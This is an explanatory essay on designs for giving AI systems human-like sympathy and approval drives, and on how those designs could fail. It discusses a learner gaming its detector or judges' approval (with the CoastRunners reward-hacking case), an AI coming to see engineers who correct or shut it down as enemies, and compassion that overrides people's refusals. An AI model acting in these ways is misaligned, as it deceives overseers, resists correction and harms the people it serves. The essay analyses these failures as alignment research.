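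| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: wanting friends to be happy | Approval: wanting friends to think well of one |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: wanting enemies to suffer | Provocation: wanting to pick fights with enemies |

Sympathy fails when people don't pay attention to someone, don't see them as a person, regard them as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believe that person is doing well. These failures can be motivated, because a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about and the easiest remedy is to think about something else. Byrnes therefore finds it more puzzling that people ever attend to a suffering friend than that they sometimes look away. Part of his answer is that people enjoy imagining others admiring their compassion.

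Sympathy also produces false alarms, such as serious concern for the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes gives the example of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA.

*Social drives 2* extends the account to approval, which Byrnes thinks explains much of why people follow norms and seek status.

### What could stand for human welfare

A face detector might enable an AI system to detect that a person is present, but not whether that person is well. The systems that Hinton hopes will mother people would need to distinguish people who are well from those who are not, so an engineer has to find something measurable that correlates with human welfare.

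Cannell has two suggestions. One is to use the same cues as people's brains, such as facial expressions, tone of voice, pupil size and blink rate, though he considers this rather complex. The other is to raise some agents in a simulated world, find the parts of their networks that have learned to represent what other agents want, and use those parts as the detector in the next generation of agents. Evolution could not do this, because an animal cannot inherit its parent's learned circuits. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth trying but may well not work.

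Cannell also proposes that AI systems maximise human empowerment, roughly people's ability to achieve whatever goals they may have later. This is simpler than targeting everything people value. A system would not need to know whether someone wants to become a doctor or a painter, because health, knowledge and money help with both.

Byrnes objects that people want power and money so that they can use them for things such as friendship, beauty and fun. An AI designed only to maximise people's empowerment would have reason to discourage this, and might even change people so that they no longer wanted to do it. In his example, automated contracts come to coordinate people better than trust does, and the AI then removes their capacity for friendship because it is no longer useful. Cannell replies that designers could have the AI maximise people's empowerment as of a certain year, such as 2048,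 and leave them free to use it afterwards. They could also add a learned model of what people want in the short term. Byrnes agrees that a fixed date would avoid this particular problem. But the short-term model would have to include friendship and fun, which brings back some of the difficulty that empowerment was supposed to remove.

Byrnes's own design does not need a welfare detector. The innate detectors only have to register that a person is involved, and the learner works out how that person feels from its own experience of feelings. This works for a child and her aunt because both have human bodies. An AI system's equivalent of displeasure might come from a low battery or a failed task, so it would have learned little about grief or a broken arm. It might try to help a grieving person with a remedy for its own displeasure, such as recharging.

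People make a milder version of this mistake. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes how sympathetic people can try to put others in situations that they would enjoy themselves. The obvious remedy is to give the AI innate signals more like a human's, but that requires research into human instincts that Byrnes says is unfinished.

### Concepts that change as the learner improves

A predictor learns to respond to particular patterns of activity, and those patterns may change as the learner understands the world better. The child probably represents her aunt differently at fourteen than at four. If the predictor still relies on the old pattern, her aunt may stop switching on the flag.

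Cannell and Byrnes handle this differently. In proxy matching, the innate circuit connects to a learned representation early and benefits as the representation improves. This assumes that the improved version keeps its connections. In Byrnes's design, the innate detectors keep operating throughout life, so each visit from the aunt gives the predictor another chance to learn the current pattern for the thought of her. Byrnes also points out that adults can recall and understand memories from decades earlier, so patterns for familiar things must stay fairly stable after early childhood.

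While the detectors keep running, every doll that activates them further teaches the learner that dolls are people. Shutting them down prevents this but leaves nothing to correct drift. In a discussion of geese under *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes considered one mechanism that could let an imprinted goose keep up with its changing representations. He worried that this mechanism might gradually go wrong and respond to patterns in noise. He suggested that imprinting might instead stop at some point and another mechanism take over, such as a liking for very familiar geese.

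An AI system could also change its understanding of what a person is. Turner uses the example of someone who learns that animals are made of cells and still recognises animals afterwards. He does not think genes contain a special procedure for this. A very capable system may have to decide whether a copied human mind or a convincing artificial companion counts as a person. Faces and voices would not help, since both could look and sound exactly like people, and the system's early experience would contain no examples of either. Continued training on ordinary people can preserve the system's concept of ordinary people, but it doesn't settle whether the new cases count.

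### Learners that satisfy the detector

A learner rewarded whenever a detector is active has a reason to activate it in the easiest way it can find. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once someone tries to maximise it. A chick has few ways to exploit its face detector, but an AI system might put up posters of faces, or find patterns that look nothing like a face but activate the detector more strongly than any real face.

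Training by reward has already produced failures of this kind. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would reflect a good race. The program instead circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. A face detector would be a proxy for people, much as the score was a proxy for racing well.

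Cannell's proposal partly guards against a system that satisfies its crude detector with posters, because the detector eventually loses its influence. The system would then choose between plans by their predicted effects on people, and it could distinguish people from posters. But it could still choose a plan that looked good only because its learned concept of welfare was wrong, and the more plans it could consider, the more likely it would be to find such a plan.

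The change to altruism is also difficult to time. Cannell wants agents to begin by pursuing their own empowerment, since they need some motive to learn before they understand anyone else. Agents that become altruistic too early may have a poor model of other people's interests, while those that change too late may already be powerful and selfish.

In Byrnes's design the rewards continue, so the danger lasts longer. He writes that a learned desire lasts only if it keeps predicting reward. A system that found films of happy people as rewarding as happy people themselves might come to want the films. Forced attention makes it harder to ignore someone in distress, but a capable system could arrange never to encounter such people. People can also exploit sympathy by pretending to suffer to get help.

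Byrnes thinks several things help human sympathy survive these temptations, including anxiety that holds people's attention, other social drives such as love, and the wish for approval. Someone who ignores a suffering friend risks being thought callous. Giving an AI system a wish for approval would motivate it to please its judges, and their approval would be one more measure it could learn to exploit. Approval would help most if the judges could see what the system did when it thought nobody was watching.

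### Systems that never had a newborn stage

Proxy matching happens early in life, when the right representation is just starting to form. Systems trained mainly on text have no comparable period. They are trained on text about people before they interact with any, and may never receive a face or a cry as input. They also have no obvious equivalent of the bodily feelings that teach the child in Byrnes's design what pain is.

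A detector for text is possible because engineers decide how words enter a network, so words arrive at predictable places, as signals from the eye do. A simple detector could respond to phrases such as "I'm in pain". But it would also respond to the same phrases from characters in novels and from other AI systems, and it would miss people who suffer without complaining. The letter-matching program suggests that a hint about relations could help where a hint about appearance cannot, but the program had only 26 concepts to sort out.

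Training on text also removes part of the problem that crude detectors were meant to solve. By the time engineers apply any reward, the network already represents people in great detail. Engineers can search the trained network for its representation of someone's distress, or train a classifier on labelled examples to find it, whereas genes can do neither. For such a system, a crude detector may be more useful as an independent check that engineers have found the right concept of a person than as a way to find it.

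Byrnes and Cannell answer instead that they are designing for AI that learns more like a brain. Byrnes wrote that he expected researchers pursuing broadly brain-like approaches to succeed, and others to fail or move towards those approaches. A method designed for such AI has little to offer if text-trained systems become dangerous before more brain-like ones replace them.

Cannell proposes testing agents in a "simbox", a closed simulated world where they have to cooperate and compete to survive. The simplest version he describes is a text adventure run by a language model. He wants the agents to grow up without any knowledge of computers or simulations, so that they cannot tell they are being tested. He would also avoid worlds whose religions promise rewards after death, because agents might then behave well only to earn them. A model already trained on internet text would not qualify, so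 engineers would have to train new agents on much more limited material. Those agents might not behave like the systems people use.

### Leaving out spite

An AI system that copied the whole of Byrnes's circuit would be capable of spite as well as compassion, and it might turn against the people trying to keep it safe. In the discussion of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes gives the example of two sisters, one who wants pizza and one who wants sushi, whose parents will buy only one of them. Each sister makes the other's evening worse, so each begins to see the other as more of an enemy. He has not worked out the mechanism in detail, but if getting in someone's way is enough to make a person an enemy, an AI system might well come to see an engineer who tries to correct it or switch it off as an enemy too.

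An engineer could leave out part of the circuit. Keeping f above zero in the formula for the child's reward would remove spite and leave compassion. Evolution may have produced something similar in rats, since Byrnes could find no evidence that they go out of their way to harm rats they dislike, beyond innate threats and attacks. He also considers the two kinds of reward that involve enemies less important for AI safety than sympathy and approval.

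Removing spite may make the system easier to exploit. A system that felt equally warmly towards everyone would want to please a swindler as much as the swindler's victim. Cannell would give more weight to the interests of agents who are themselves altruistic, but the system would then have to judge who deserved its help, and could judge wrongly. The engineer would also have to keep the system from learning spite, since even without an innate liking for revenge it might discover that threats work.

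Compassion on its own can also do harm. Byrnes notes that sympathy gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, or to put the friend in a machine that supplies pleasant experiences, even if the friend has refused. He thinks the wish for approval usually stops them. An AI system that could change what people approve of could get around that restraint.

### Whether anyone has tried it

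Nobody appears to have built and tested a system that uses either design to attach a social reward to a learned representation of people. Byrnes's 2026 paper is a theoretical sketch, and Cannell's simbox is still a proposal.

Some of the parts have worked separately. Ullman and colleagues' program used a crude detector to teach a better one, but its learner received no reward for anything that happened to people. Cannell cites a 2021 experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques as a demonstration of the basic idea in simple environments. In it, artificial agents learned to help others by increasing what the others were able to do. But those agents had no complex learned model of the world, so the experimenters did not have to find another agent's interests inside one.

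Researchers could run a small test of Byrnes's design without human-level AI by giving simulated agents a few bodily needs, a crude detector for one another and a reward based on the formula above. They could then switch off forced attention in some agents and, in others, keep attention on the agent's own body when it met a companion. If Byrnes is right, agents without forced attention should attach the flag to whatever they were thinking about, and agents that kept attending to their own bodies should confuse a companion's hunger with their own. Agents with the full design should feed a hungry companion even when they had just eaten.
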